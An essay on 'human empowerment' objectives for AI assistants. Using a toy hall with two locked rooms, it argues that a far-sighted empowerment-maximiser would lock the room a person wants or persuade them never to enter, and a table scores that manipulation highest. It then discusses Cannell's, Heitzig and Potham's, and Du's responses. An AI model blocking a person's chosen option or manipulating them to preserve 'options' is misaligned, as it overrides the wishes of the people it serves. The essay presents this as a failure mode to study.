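People often give up options, usually for good reasons. Myers and colleagues mention a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer places to go on holiday. The researchers don't want assistants to discourage people from having children, but they acknowledge that maximising empowerment could conflict with such a choice.

This could happen in the hall with two locking rooms. Suppose a person in the hall wants to enter room A and will do so as soon as it is unlocked. An assistant controls the locks and maximises the person's one-step empowerment with a discount factor of 0.9.

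| What the assistant does | What the person does | Total empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Locks both rooms | Stays in the hall | 0 |
| Unlocks both rooms | Enters room A | 1.58 |
| Unlocks only room B | Stays in the hall | 10 |
| Unlocks both and talks the person into waiting | Stays in the hall | 15.8 |

An assistant that looked only at the present would unlock both rooms, because this gives the person the most choice now. A far-sighted assistant would do better by locking room A, the one the person wants, or by persuading them never to go in. It wouldn't need to be told their goal, because it could learn by trial and error that people keep their options for longer when room A is locked.

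The assistant has no reason to take away all of the person's choices, because that would reduce the person's empowerment. It does have a reason to offer choices the person won't use, which is a way of refusing, on the person's behalf, to commit.

In the essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell argues that human empowerment covers most of what people value. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes and others object that people want some things for their own sake, and that an agent devoted to human empowerment would resist choices that give up options.

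Cannell answers the first objection by tracing nearly all such desires back to empowerment. The same reasoning suggests a reply to the second. If a child or a friendship increases a person's influence over the long run, a sufficiently far-sighted agent would count it as a gain. Choosing between holiday destinations would matter little by comparison.

This reply works for some choices. An assistant with a horizon of a week might advise against going to medical school, while one with a horizon of twenty years would count the careers it opens up. But the reply doesn't work for the person in the hall, who wants to be in the room and whose options never recover after entering it. Someone who gives away their savings or spends their last years caring for a parent may be in the same position. A longer horizon makes the assistant more opposed to such choices, because it counts the lost options for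 longer.

Even if Cannell is right about most of what people value, the rest could still matter a great deal. A weak assistant that mainly opens doors and clears paths would rarely encounter cases where the score and the person's wishes differ, but a powerful one would look for whatever raises the score most, even in those cases. Heitzig and Potham have their robot maximise human power only approximately for a similar reason. They expect any measure of power to miss some subtle aspects of it, which full maximisation might drive to undesirable extremes.

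Their own measure doesn't remove the conflict. With $\gamma_h = 0.9$ and $\zeta = 2$, a person in the unlocked hall has 1.39 bits of power, counting each of the three places as a possible goal. Once they enter room A, they have 0 bits, even though they are where they want to be. The robot treats all possible goals alike, so it can't distinguish this person from one who walked into the wrong room.

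Heitzig and Potham therefore suggest a compromise in which the robot forms beliefs about the person's goals and gives more weight to the more likely ones. With equal weights, the sum inside the logarithm is 0.87 in the hall and 0.33 in room A. If the robot is 95 per cent sure that the person wants room A, and divides the rest equally between the other two places, the sum is 0.81 in the hall and 0.95 in room A, so the robot prefers to let the person in. It has the same preference whenever it is more than about 83 per cent sure.

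Du and colleagues also recommend combining the two approaches, because in their block world guessing the goal was faster and increasing empowerment was more reliable. The robot then has to guess the human's goal again, which human empowerment was meant to avoid. But while it is unsure, it still takes the other possible goals into account, so it has a reason not to put a block on top of any of them.
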